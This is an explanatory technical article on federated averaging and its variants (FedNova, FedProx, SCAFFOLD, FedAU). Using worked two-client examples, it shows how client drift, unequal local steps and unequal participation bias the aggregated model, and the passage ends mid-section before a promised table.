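# Unequal client data in federated learning: weighting clients by participation and mixing their models

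## How federated averaging works and how client data differ

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on the devices or in the institutions that collected them. Phones can jointly train a keyboard's next-word predictor without sharing their users' messages, and hospitals can jointly train a model that reads scans without sharing the scans. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a coordinating server, which combines the clients' changes.

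In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). Pang, Ergetu and colleagues (2026) still describe FedAvg as the de facto choice in their paper, *Automating Aggregation Strategy Selection in Federated Learning*. When clients hold different data, do different amounts of training or take part at different rates, the averaged model can train slowly or end up serving some clients much better than others. Many modifications of FedAvg try to fix these problems. Some weight clients by how often they take part, and others have clients combine more than their finished models.

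### One round of FedAvg

A model is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called parameters, written $w$. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts a set of examples, and training means changing $w$ to bring the loss down. Suppose there are $K$ clients, client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples in total, and $F_k(w)$ is the average loss on that client's examples. FedAvg aims to minimize

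$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

This is the target objective, the weighted sum of client losses that the designer wants to minimize. With these weights, it equals the average loss over all the pooled examples, so a client with ten times the data has ten times the weight. A designer who wants clients to count equally, whatever their size, could choose a different target with weights of $1/K$.

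Training runs in rounds, and a round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients, the set $S_t$, and sends each of them the current model $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client splits its examples into small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves its copy of the model a small step the opposite way. It goes through its whole dataset $E$ times.
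3. Each client sends its locally trained model $w_{t+1}^k$ back to the server.
4. The server averages the returned models in proportion to their numbers of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{m_t}\, w_{t+1}^k, \qquad m_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

For example, three clients, Ann, Ben and Cleo, have 100, 300 and 600 examples and train a model with a single parameter. They start from the same model and return the values 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Their aggregation weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the new global value is $0.1 \times 2.0 + 0.3 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. The unweighted average would be about 1.17.

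If Cleo's phone loses its connection, the server divides by the remaining 400 examples, so the weights become 0.25 and 0.75 and the new value is 1.25. Early versions of the FedAvg paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016), had the wrong denominator. Their pseudocode summed over all $K$ clients with weights $n_k/n$, which an erratum in the later text corrects. Read literally, the old formula would turn Ann's 2.0 and Ben's 1.0 into 0.5, a value below both, because the weights of the clients present add up to only 0.4.

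If every client took part and made just one gradient step on all its data, the averaging would be harmless. It would reproduce ordinary gradient descent on the target objective exactly, since

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta \nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta \nabla f(w_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. With several local steps the identity fails. From the second step on, clients compute their gradients at models that have already moved apart, and each local model heads towards its own optimum, which researchers call client drift. Large clients also move further. A client makes $E n_k / B$ steps per round with batches of size $B$, so with $E = 5$ and $B = 10$ Ann makes 50 steps and Cleo 300. Cleo's data therefore enter twice, through her weight in the average and through the distance her model travels.

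Designers accept this because communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, and phones that join only when they are charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. Local computation is a minor constraint by comparison. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, FedAvg reached 85% accuracy after 2,000 rounds. Ordinary training needed 99,000 updates to match that, and each update would have required a round of communication in a federated system. The test measured this saving in an easy case, because all clients held the same amount of data and an even mix of classes.

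It is also not obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks should work. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server sends every client the same model at the start of a round. However, both sets of images were random samples from the same collection, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when clients have different kinds of data.

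### Label, feature and quantity skew

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each example is drawn independently from the same distribution, like repeated throws of one die. If clients received examples at random, each client's data would be IID and its loss would be an unbiased but noisy estimate of the target. Real clients collect their own data, which differ from client to client in several ways. Such data are called non-IID or statistically heterogeneous.

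Label skew is a difference between clients in the mix of classes. *Toward Data Heterogeneity of Federated Learning* (Huang and Hu, 2022) gives the example of handwritten postcodes, where zeros are much more common in China than in the United States. A digit reader trained on Chinese mail therefore has more examples of zeros to learn from.

Feature skew means that clients' inputs differ, even when their classes are the same. For example, drones that photograph the same kinds of vehicle produce different pictures if one has a better camera, or flies in sunshine while another flies in a thunderstorm (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Semi-supervised Federated Learning for Images Automatic Recognition in Internet of Drones*).

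Quantity skew is a difference in the number of examples. One person types hundreds of messages a day and another types three.

Pang and colleagues list a fourth kind of difference, in which the correct label for the same input varies between clients. One person may keep the same sort of photo that another deletes, so no single model that sees only the photo can be right for both. More careful averaging cannot remove that conflict. With the other three kinds, a single good model may well exist, and the difficulty is in finding it.

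Clients' data usually differ in several of these ways at once. For example, a wildlife camera in a forest differs from one on a farm in the animals it records, the lighting, and how often animals walk past.

### How researchers imitate skew

Few research groups have access to thousands of real phones, so most experiments split an ordinary public dataset unevenly among simulated clients. How the data are split determines what the experiment can show.

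The oldest way to simulate unequal client data gives each client only a few classes. McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 pieces of 300 images, and gave two pieces to each of 100 clients. Under this split, which they called pathological, most clients held only two of the ten digits. Every client still had 600 images, so the split tests label skew without quantity skew.

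A more adjustable method is to draw each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose outcomes are sets of shares that add up to one. Usually one number, the Dirichlet parameter, sets the skew. A small value gives highly skewed clients and a large value gives nearly uniform ones (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*). Researchers write the parameter as $\alpha$ or $\mu$, and its scale is easy to read backwards.

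How small is small? With $c$ classes and parameter $\alpha$, the chance that two examples drawn at random from the same client's class mix belong to the same class is $(\alpha+1)/(c\alpha+1)$ on average. For ten classes this gives:

| Dirichlet parameter | Chance that two examples from one client share a class |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 10 | 11% |
| no skew | 10% |

A client with two equally common classes would score 50%. By this measure, a parameter of 0.1 is about as severe as the two-digit split, while a parameter of 10 produces hardly any skew. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) used parameters of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 in *Semi-Supervised Federated Learning with non-IID Data*, so two of their four settings are close to the even case.

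Quantity skew is easy to simulate. Huang and Hu gave a normal client 6,000 training images and a deprived one 600. For feature skew, Pang and colleagues added noise to some clients' sensor readings. Other datasets divide naturally into clients. McMahan and colleagues made each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays a client, which gave 1,146 clients, many with only a few lines and a few with a great many. These clients differ in both style and amount of data, as real clients do, which makes it harder to tell which difference harmed the model. Dang and colleagues recommend that experimenters report both the splitting procedure and a numerical measure of the resulting skew. Without these details, readers may not realize that two papers that both tested on "non-IID data" used very different kinds or degrees of skew.

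### Unequal participation

All these recipes make the data unequal, but they don't specify which clients take part in each round. A client's participation rate is the share of rounds in which it returns an update. In this literature, "frequency" also refers to how often a client takes part, not to the frequencies of a Fourier transform.

Some clients participate more often than others purely by chance. In the 2021 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the server picked 5 of 100 clients at random in each of 150 rounds. Each client would take part 7.5 times on average, but roughly a quarter would be expected to take part fewer than five times or more than ten. These chance differences shrink in relative terms as training goes on, whereas a phone whose owner rarely charges it overnight will keep participating less often than others.

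When clients differ in both their data and how often they participate, the average is biased towards those that participate most. If all clients held the same mix of data, a lasting difference in participation would do little harm, because updates from frequent clients would carry much the same information as updates from rare ones. If the data differ but all clients participate equally often, the average varies from round to round without a consistent bias towards any client.

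A client's data and how often it participates are likely to be related. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that speakers of American English probably plug in their phones at different times from speakers of British English, so a server that trains at a given hour gets data mostly from one dialect. Dang and colleagues note that battery, bandwidth and hardware affect which devices take part and how often. In a sensor network, hardware also affects the data, so a cheap device may well take grainier pictures and drop out more often. The FedAvg paper left this problem out of its experiments, in which a simulated server drew clients uniformly at random from a fixed list. Many later experiments do the same, so they cannot reveal bias caused by differences in availability.

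### Where a remedy can act

The steps of a round offer three places to intervene.

Local training is the most direct. FedProx, a well-known variant of FedAvg, adds a penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_t \rVert^2$ to each client's loss, where $w_t$ is the model the server sent, so that straying far from it costs something. (This $\mu$ is unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter.)

A designer can also change the aggregation weights without changing how clients train. FedNova, another variant, divides each client's update by its number of local steps before the server averages the updates. Other rules raise the weight of clients that rarely take part, or base the weights on training loss. These changes add little overhead, since the server often already has the necessary counts.

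The remaining option is to change what the clients mix. Besides finished models, they can share summaries of their data, several specialized models, or part of the state of the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into model updates. This gives each client more information to use, but tends to require more communication or reduce privacy.

### Six methods named FedMix

The word "mix" can describe all three kinds of intervention, and several groups chose the name FedMix for methods that have little else in common. Adding a word before the name distinguishes these methods.

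- Averaged-data FedMix comes from Yoon, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *FedMix*: clients share averages of batches of their examples, and each client blends these averages into its own training.
- Mixture-of-experts FedMix, by Reisser, Louizos and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Mixture of Experts*, trains several specialized models at once, and each client learns which of them to rely on for its own data.
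- Semi-supervised FedMix is the method in both papers by Zhang and colleagues, for cases where most data have no labels: the server blends a model trained on labelled data, a model trained on unlabelled data and the previous global model, and a companion rule called FedFreq gives frequent participants less weight.
- Combined FedMix, by Huang and Hu, joins the FedProx penalty to the FedNova weighting.
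- Segmentation FedMix, from *FedMix* (2022), a paper on marking out regions in medical images, sets aggregation weights partly by the amount of data and partly by each client's training loss.
- FedMIX-P, by Liu (2026), in *FedMIX-P*, mixes preconditioners, the part of an optimizer that rescales or rotates a gradient before the step: at every local step a client uses a blend of its own preconditioner and one shared by the server.

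A good result for one of the three FedMix methods is not evidence for another, and even the symbol $\lambda$ means something different in each. In averaged-data FedMix, $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of other clients' data enters the blend. In FedMIX-P, it is the share of the client's own preconditioner, so a larger $\lambda$ means less sharing. In segmentation FedMix, it scales the loss term in the aggregation weight and does not mix anything between clients.

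## What calculation shows about drift and unequal local work

FedAvg can settle on the wrong model even with no noise, no dropouts and unlimited rounds. A hand calculation with two clients and a one-parameter model is enough to show how this happens.

### Two clients and one parameter

Let each client's loss be a parabola,

$$F(x) = \frac{a}{2}(x-b)^2,$$

where $b$ is the client's optimum and $a$ is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of it. Dora's optimum is 0 and Emil's is 1, and they count equally in the target objective. Dora's curvature is 1 and Emil's is 4. Feature skew can produce such a difference. If the model predicts an output as $x$ times a sensor reading, the curvature is the average squared reading, so a sensor whose readings are twice as large gives four times the curvature.

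The gradient is $a(x-b)$. A step of size $s$ therefore multiplies the distance to the optimum by $1-sa$, and after $K$ steps the client has covered a fraction

$$c = 1-(1-sa)^K$$

of the way to its own optimum. The server averages the two results. The average stops changing when Dora's pull towards 0 balances Emil's pull towards 1, which happens at

$$x = \frac{c_{\text{Dora}} \cdot 0 + c_{\text{Emil}} \cdot 1}{c_{\text{Dora}} + c_{\text{Emil}}}.$$

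Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, derive the same result for any number of clients and parameters.

Weighting the optima by curvature gives the correct answer, $4/(1+4) = 0.80$. With one local step per round, FedAvg finds it exactly, because $c$ is then $sa$. With ten steps of size 0.1, Dora covers 65% of the distance to her optimum and Emil 99%, so FedAvg settles at $0.99/(0.65+0.99) = 0.60$, where the loss is 24% above its minimum. Emil's loss has four times the curvature of Dora's, but his optimum gets only about 1.5 times the weight of hers because he has nearly reached it. The error grows with the number of local steps. FedAvg settles at 0.77 with two steps and 0.69 with five, and it approaches 0.50, the plain average of the two optima, as the number of steps increases.

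FedAvg with ten local steps settles faster than the one-step version, but not on the right answer. Starting from 0, it comes within 0.02 of its final value in two rounds, while the one-step version needs 13 rounds to come within 0.02 of the right answer.

This is client drift in its simplest form. Suppose the server sends out the correct value, 0.80. Dora's copy moves to 0.28 and Emil's to 1.00, and the average is 0.64, so one round of training has made a perfect model worse. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the effect with a similar pair of clients and points out that it persists even when every client takes part and computes exact gradients.

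If both clients instead have the same curvature, they cover the same fraction of the distance to their optima, so FedAvg settles at the correct value, 0.50, for any number of local steps. The result would still be correct if the optima were a thousand units apart, so different data do not by themselves bias the average.

Unequal curvatures can be harmless too. We can add two clients to the example so that each optimum, 0 and 1, is shared by one client with curvature 1 and one with curvature 4. The errors then cancel, and FedAvg again settles at the correct 0.50. They could not cancel in the original example because the client with the higher curvature also had the higher optimum.

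### Shrinking the step size

If the steps are very small, a client's model hardly moves during a round, and $K$ local steps have nearly the same effect as one step $K$ times as long. Dora and Emil settle at 0.778 with ten steps of size 0.01, and at 0.798 with ten steps of size 0.001. For small steps of size $s$, the error is about $0.24(K-1)s$, so it disappears as $s$ goes to zero.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data*, proved a general version of this. They assumed that each client's loss has curvature between two positive limits (it is "strongly convex" and "smooth"), that gradients are bounded, and that every client makes the same number of local steps, $E$. If the step size then falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ counts local steps, the expected excess loss falls as $1/T$ after $T$ steps. The result also holds when the server draws a few clients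 at random, provided that it draws and weights them suitably. The differences between clients enter the bound through a constant,

$$B = \sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 6L\Gamma + 8(E-1)^2G^2,$$

where $p_k$ is a client's weight, $\sigma_k^2$ limits the noise in its gradients, $L$ is the upper limit on curvature and $G$ the limit on gradient size. $\Gamma$ measures heterogeneity as the lowest loss that a shared model can reach minus the average loss if each client could keep its own best model. A larger $B$ means slower guaranteed progress, but the model still reaches the optimum eventually.

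Li, Yang and colleagues also proved that no such guarantee is possible with a fixed step size. They constructed a regression problem in which FedAvg with a fixed step size $\eta$ and more than one local step ends at a distance of at least order $(E-1)\eta$ from the optimum, even with exact gradients. Dora and Emil's error has the same form. The theorem is about a problem designed for the proof, however, and the equal-curvature example shows that a fixed step size does no harm in some others.

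Smaller steps reduce the benefit of local training. Ten local steps of 0.01 move Dora and Emil's model about as far in a round as one step of 0.1, but leave a small error that the single step avoids. Li, Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their bound, where the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy first falls and then rises as $E$ increases, and $E$ must not grow faster than about the square root of $T$.

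A designer can instead keep the step size fixed and reduce the number of local steps during training. *Faster Federated Learning with Decaying Number of Local SGD Steps* (2023) bounds the error under this schedule, again for strongly convex losses. One part of the error falls as $1/T$, and another stays proportional to the step size, as it does in ordinary training with noisy gradients and a fixed step. Dora and Emil compute exact gradients, so they would reach 0.80 once the schedule reduced them to one local step.

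### Unequal numbers of local steps

Now suppose both curvatures are 1, but Dora's old phone completes two local steps per round while Emil's new one completes 20. With a step size of 0.1, Dora moves 19% of the way to her optimum each round, and Emil moves 88% of the way to his. FedAvg settles at 0.82, whereas the correct answer is 0.50.

The value 0.82 exactly minimizes a different objective, in which Emil's loss counts 4.6 times as much as Dora's. Training converges, but to the minimum of the wrong weighted sum of losses, a problem called objective inconsistency.

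Here a smaller step size makes the error larger. As the steps shrink, each client's movement becomes proportional to its number of steps, and the result approaches $20/22 = 0.91$. Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that a client with intended weight $p_i$ and $\tau_i$ local steps has an effective weight of

$$w_i = \frac{p_i\tau_i}{\sum_j p_j\tau_j}$$

in this limit. If Ann, Ben and Cleo go through their data equally often, their intended weights of 10%, 30% and 60% turn into effective weights of about 2%, 20% and 78%, in proportion to the squares of the dataset sizes. Quantity skew alone can therefore bias FedAvg if the clients' optima also differ.

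The error that remains after unlimited training depends on two quantities, according to the same analysis. One is the mismatch between intended and effective weights,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i-w_i)^2}{w_i},$$

which is about 2.0 for Dora and Emil's two and 20 steps. The other, $\kappa^2$, measures how much the clients' gradients differ. Wang, Liu and colleagues proved that the squared gradient of the target objective can get stuck at a level of order $\chi^2\kappa^2$. The error vanishes if the effective weights match the intended ones or if all clients have the same loss function.

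The server could make every client do the same number of steps, but then it would have to wait for the slowest phone. FedNova, which Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed, lets clients do what they can and divides each update by the number of steps behind it. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that client $i$ returns, the server computes

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \Bigl(\sum_j p_j\tau_j\Bigr)\sum_i p_i\frac{\Delta_i}{\tau_i}.$$

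The sum in brackets restores the overall length of the update. In the example it equals 11, so the server multiplies Dora's update by 5.5 and Emil's by 0.55 before averaging.

With steps of 0.1, however, FedNova settles at 0.32, on the other side of the correct answer. Emil's later steps are shorter than his early ones because he is already close to his optimum. His 20 steps take him only 4.6 times as large a fraction of the way as Dora's two, and dividing by the step counts corrects for a factor of ten. FedNova is still closer than FedAvg, which misses by 0.32 where FedNova misses by 0.18. Smaller steps remove the rest of its error:

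| Step size | FedAvg, curvatures 1 and 4, ten steps each (correct: 0.800) | FedAvg, equal curvatures, 2 and 20 steps (correct: 0.500) | FedNova, equal curvatures, 2 and 20 steps (correct: 0.500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.822 | 0.316 |
| 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.901 | 0.478 |
| 0.001 | 0.798 | 0.908 | 0.498 |

This agrees with what Wang, Liu and colleagues proved. They state in their abstract that FedNova eliminates objective inconsistency, but their theorem sets the step size to $\sqrt{m/(\tilde\tau T)}$, where $m$ is the number of clients, $\tilde\tau$ the average number of local steps and $T$ the number of rounds, so the steps are smaller when longer training is planned. With that step size, FedNova approaches a stationary point of the target objective, where its gradient is zero, even if the step counts change from round to round. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks,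 that point need not be the best model. At a fixed step size, dividing by the step count is only an approximate correction.

Local optimizers with momentum need a different divisor. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, so an early gradient contributes to every later step in the round. With a fraction of 0.9, Dora's two steps give her gradients a total weight of 2.9, and Emil's 20 steps give his a total of about 121. His total is about 42 times hers, although he takes only ten times as many steps. FedNova's general form divides each client's update by its total.

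### FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedNova corrects updates after clients have finished training. FedProx and SCAFFOLD change the local steps themselves.

Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced the FedProx penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w-w_t\rVert^2$, which acts like a spring that pulls the local model back towards the server's. In the one-parameter problem, the fraction covered becomes

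$$c = \frac{a}{a+\mu}\Bigl[1-\bigl(1-s(a+\mu)\bigr)^K\Bigr],$$

so even an unlimited number of local steps takes a client no further than $a/(a+\mu)$ of the way to its optimum. That cap limits the advantage of a client that makes many steps. With $\mu = 5$ and steps of 0.1, Dora's two steps cover 14% of the distance and Emil's 20 cover 17%, and the average settles at 0.54 instead of 0.82.

The penalty slows convergence, so each round now closes 15% of the remaining distance to the final value, compared with 53% under FedAvg. Wang, Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in general. A stronger penalty brings the effective weights closer to the intended ones, and setting $\eta\mu = 1$ removes the mismatch, but FedProx then makes only about as much progress per round as if each client had taken a single step. FedProx requires no extra communication, but its user must choose $\mu$.

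Systems built on FedAvg commonly discard the work of devices that miss a deadline, which can bias the model if slow devices hold distinctive data. FedProx accepts their unfinished work, and Li, Sahu and colleagues also intended the penalty to limit the harm from combining it with the work of faster devices.

Combined FedMix uses FedProx and FedNova together. In their pseudocode, Huang and Hu divide each update by the plain number of local steps. But the FedProx penalty has already made Emil's 20 steps count for less, so the division corrects the same imbalance a second time. With $\mu = 1$ and steps of 0.1, the combination settles at 0.22, further from 0.50 than FedNova alone. With the divisor that Wang, Liu and colleagues give for penalized steps, it settles at 0.37.

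SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each local step. Every client stores a control variate $h_k$, an estimate of its own gradient, and the server keeps their average $h$. A local step is

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta\bigl(\nabla F_k(y) - h_k + h\bigr).$$

The client subtracts what is specific to its own data and adds the direction all clients together would move. At the correct value of 0.80 in the first example, Dora's gradient is 0.8 and Emil's is −0.8, so their average is zero. FedAvg would move both copies away from this value, but under SCAFFOLD with accurate control variates, each corrected gradient is zero and both copies stay there. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise describes the ideal control variate as one that cancels the client's own gradient at the shared optimum, so that all clients converge to the same point.

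Karimireddy and colleagues explain the method with a simplified version, in which the control variates are exact gradients at the model that the server has just sent. If Dora and Emil start from 0 and use this version, the first three rounds give 0.90, 0.79 and 0.80. The table compares where the methods settle with steps of 0.1:

| Method | Curvatures 1 and 4, ten steps each | Equal curvatures, 2 and 20 steps |
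|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| FedAvg | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| FedProx, $\mu = 1$ | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| FedProx, $\mu = 5$ | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| FedNova | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| SCAFFOLD, exact control variates | 0.80 | 0.50 |

FedNova does not correct for unequal curvatures, because with equal step counts it is identical to FedAvg. SCAFFOLD gets both answers right, but it doubles the communication, because the server and each client also send each other a second vector as long as the model. Clients must also keep their control variates from one round to the next, so a phone that joins once a month would correct its steps with a month-old gradient.

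In practice, control variates also lag behind the model, which can matter when step counts vary. Wang, Liu and colleagues point out that SCAFFOLD's design assumes equal numbers of steps. In their simulation with 30 clients and parabolic losses, a related method, VRLSGD, diverged when the step counts changed at random.

### Are the worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

Most theory about FedAvg measures heterogeneity by gradient dissimilarity, which is how much the clients' gradients at the same model differ from their average. For any level $G$ of dissimilarity, Karimireddy and colleagues constructed strongly convex losses on which FedAvg with two or more local steps still has an error of at least order $G^2/R^2$ after $R$ rounds, even with exact gradients and full participation. Ordinary gradient descent, with one step per round, reduces its error by a constant factor every round on these losses,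 so it eventually overtakes FedAvg. They also proved that SCAFFOLD's convergence doesn't depend on $G$.

Yet FedAvg often works well in practice. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue that theorists had been measuring the wrong thing. Standard proofs add up how far each client's update deviates, but the server applies only the average, in which deviations in opposite directions cancel.

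They propose a different measure, the average drift at optimum. To compute it, start every client at the best shared model $w^*$, let each take $H$ local steps of size $\eta$, and average the results to get $\bar{w}$. The measure is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert w^* - \bar{w}\rVert}{\eta H}.$$

In the first example, the average moved from 0.80 to 0.64 in ten steps of size 0.1, so $\rho$ is 0.16. With equal curvatures of 1, the two gradients at the optimum are 0.5 and −0.5, but the movements cancel, so $\rho$ is zero. Moving the optima further apart would increase the gradient dissimilarity without limit but leave $\rho$ at zero. The heterogeneity measure $\Gamma$ used by Li, Yang and colleagues would also grow, although FedAvg's final answer would remain correct.

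Wang, Das and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses and exact gradients, FedAvg's squared distance from the optimum after $T$ rounds is at most of order

$$\exp\Bigl(-\frac{T}{16\kappa}\min\{\kappa,H\}\Bigr)+\rho^2,$$

where $\kappa$ is now the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature allowed. If $\rho$ is zero, the error falls exponentially and extra local steps speed it up, until $H$ reaches $\kappa$. Differences between clients then cost nothing. Earlier bounds based on gradient dissimilarity promised only an error of order $1/T^2$ in the same setting.

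Wang, Das and colleagues give an example in which $\rho$ is close to zero. Many clients fit a linear model, and their inputs differ but their labels follow the same rule plus random noise. Because each client has few examples, the noise pulls its optimum away from the true rule. The curvature of each client's loss depends on its inputs, which are unrelated to the noise, so the errors cancel across clients as they did in the four-client example. With $M$ clients and $n$ examples each, the drift is of order $1/\sqrt{nM}$, so it shrinks as clients join, while gradient dissimilarity stays of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

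They also measured drift on two datasets divided by user, handwritten characters and Stack Overflow posts. They trained a model centrally to approximate the optimum, then had the clients train from it. As the clients took more local steps, their individual deviations grew, but the average drift stayed close to zero. During a FedAvg run on the handwritten characters, the usual upper bound was about ten times the squared average bias at rounds 50 and 100.

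I find this a persuasive explanation of why gradient dissimilarity exaggerates the problem, but weaker evidence that heterogeneity is harmless. The evidence comes from only two datasets, and the theorem assumes strong convexity, which does not hold for neural networks in general. Every client in the analysis also takes the same number of steps, which excludes the bias that FedNova addresses. Wang, Das and colleagues accept that heterogeneity slows FedAvg on artificially extreme splits, and suggest training personalized models where the drift is very large.

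The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest. Karimireddy and colleagues had already found that differences in curvature determine how useful local steps are. They showed that, for parabolic losses, SCAFFOLD benefits from up to about $\beta/\delta$ local steps, where $\beta$ is the largest curvature and $\delta$ is the largest difference between a client's curvature and the average. This limit does not depend on the distance between the clients' optima. For Dora and Emil, with curvatures of 1 and 4, it is $4/1.5$, or roughly three steps.

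*What Makes Local Updates Effective* (2025) returns to this question, examining the roles of heterogeneity and smoothness. It draws on work by Patel, Glasgow and others, including an analysis of "second-order" heterogeneity, or differences in curvature.

*Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (Tang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) calls the effect of heterogeneity on FedAvg "not fully settled" and reports experiments in which standard FedAvg fails. The clients learn to solve the equations of physical processes such as the spread of heat. They all observe the same physical law, but their inputs come from ranges that do not overlap. The failure shows that a shared rule linking inputs to outputs is not enough to protect FedAvg when the model is a neural network and each client sees only its own part of the input space. This does not contradict the theorem of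 Wang, Das and colleagues, which covers linear models and very many clients.

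## What proofs show about weighting clients by participation

A client that joins few rounds loses influence over the model, just as a client that makes few local steps does. FedNova can divide an update by the number of local steps that produced it, because each client can count its own steps. Dividing by the participation rate is harder, because nobody knows the rate in advance and a client that rarely joins sends nothing in most rounds.

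### Two clients with unequal participation

Suppose Dora and Emil again have optima of 0 and 1, but now have equal curvatures of 1 and take equal numbers of local steps. If both always took part, FedAvg would settle at the correct value of 0.50. Now suppose Dora takes part in 90% of rounds and Emil in 10%, independently of each other and of earlier rounds. Because participation is random, the model keeps fluctuating around a fixed value.

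If the server adds up the updates and divides by two, the total number of clients, Dora's average pull is nine times Emil's and the model settles around 0.10. If the server divides by the number of clients present, the result is slightly worse for Emil. His update counts fully in the 1% of rounds when he is alone, but only half in the 9% that he shares with Dora, so his average share is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, while hers is 0.81 + 0.045 = 0.855. The model settles around 0.055/(0.055 + 0.855) = 0.06, where the loss is 77% above its minimum.

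Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias. The server divides each update by the client's participation rate, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the total number of clients. Dora's updates are multiplied by 1.11 and Emil's by 10, so each client's multiplier averages 1 over all rounds, including those it misses. The expected update is the same as with full participation, and the model settles around 0.50.

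Dividing each client's update by its participation rate adds noise. For a client with rate $p$, the multiplier is $1/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is $(1-p)/p$, which is 0.11 for Dora and 9 for Emil. With one local step of size 0.1, the model fluctuates around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is still a smaller error than a bias of 0.40. A step size of 0.01 reduces the standard deviation to 0.05. But with ten local steps of size 0.1, the average squared error grows without limit. If the model is at 0.50 and only Emil participates, his update of 0.33 is multiplied by ten and divided by two, which moves the model to 2.13, far beyond his own optimum.

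The server can undo the correction if it rescales the weights in every round so that they add up to one, as an average of models requires. A client that is the only participant in a round then has a weight of one, whatever its participation rate. Dora participates alone in 81% of rounds, so the model settles around 0.10 instead of 0.50. With hundreds of clients in each round, the total weight hardly varies and rescaling does little harm.

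Wang and Ji (2023), in *A Lightweight Method for Tackling Unknown Participation Statistics in Federated Averaging*, proved a general version of these results. If client $n$ takes part with probability $p_n$ and the server multiplies its updates by a constant aggregation weight $\omega_n$, FedAvg minimizes

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\omega_n p_n F_n(x), \qquad P=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\omega_n p_n.$$

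The gradient of $h$ approaches zero as training gets longer and the steps get smaller. Plain FedAvg sets every $\omega_n$ to 1, so each client counts in proportion to its participation rate. Setting $\omega_n = 1/p_n$ makes all clients count equally.

For any other target, a client's aggregation weight should be its target weight divided by its participation rate. If Ann, Ben and Cleo should count for 10%, 30% and 60%, in line with their data, and they take part in 20%, 50% and 90% of rounds, their aggregation weights should be in the ratio 0.50 to 0.60 to 0.67. Ann has a sixth of Cleo's data, but each of her updates should count three quarters as much as one of Cleo's because she takes part less often.

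The theorem assumes that every client makes the same number of local steps. If they do not, and the steps are small, a client's effective weight is proportional to its participation rate times its number of steps. If Dora made 20 steps per round and Emil made two, his effective weight would be one ninetieth of hers. Correcting for participation alone would still leave him with a tenth of her weight.

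### Estimating the rates during training

In practice, the server has to estimate each client's participation rate $p$. Wang and Ji's method, FedAU, uses the gaps between a client's appearances to do this. A client that takes part in one round out of ten has an average gap of ten rounds, so the average gap estimates $1/p$ directly.

Each client counts the rounds since it last took part. When it takes part again, it records the count as a gap and starts again from zero. Its aggregation weight is the average of all the gaps it has recorded, or 1 if it has recorded none. If the count reaches a cutoff, $K$, the client records a gap of $K$ and starts again, even if it has not taken part.

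For example, suppose a client takes part in rounds 2 and 9, counting from round 0. Without a cutoff, it records gaps of 3 and 7, so its weight after round 9 is their average, 5, which is correct for two appearances in ten rounds. With $K = 5$, it records 3, then 5 when the count reaches the cutoff, then 2, and the average is 3.33.

These weights apply only from round 10 onwards. The update the client sends in round 9 gets the client's weight as of the end of round 8, which is 3 without a cutoff and 4 with one. Wang and Ji exclude the current round because their proof needs the weight to be independent of what the client does in that round.

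The cutoff prevents one long absence from producing an extreme weight. Suppose a client first appears in round 400 and returns in round 410. Without a cutoff, it has recorded a single gap of 401, so its second update gets a weight of 401. With $K = 50$, it has recorded eight gaps of 50 and one of 1, so the update gets a weight of about 45.

But the cutoff also makes the weights of rare clients too small. If a client takes part independently in each round with probability $p$, the average recorded gap is

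$$\frac{1-(1-p)^K}{p}$$

instead of $1/p$. The table shows how this affects Emil, whose correct weight is 10.

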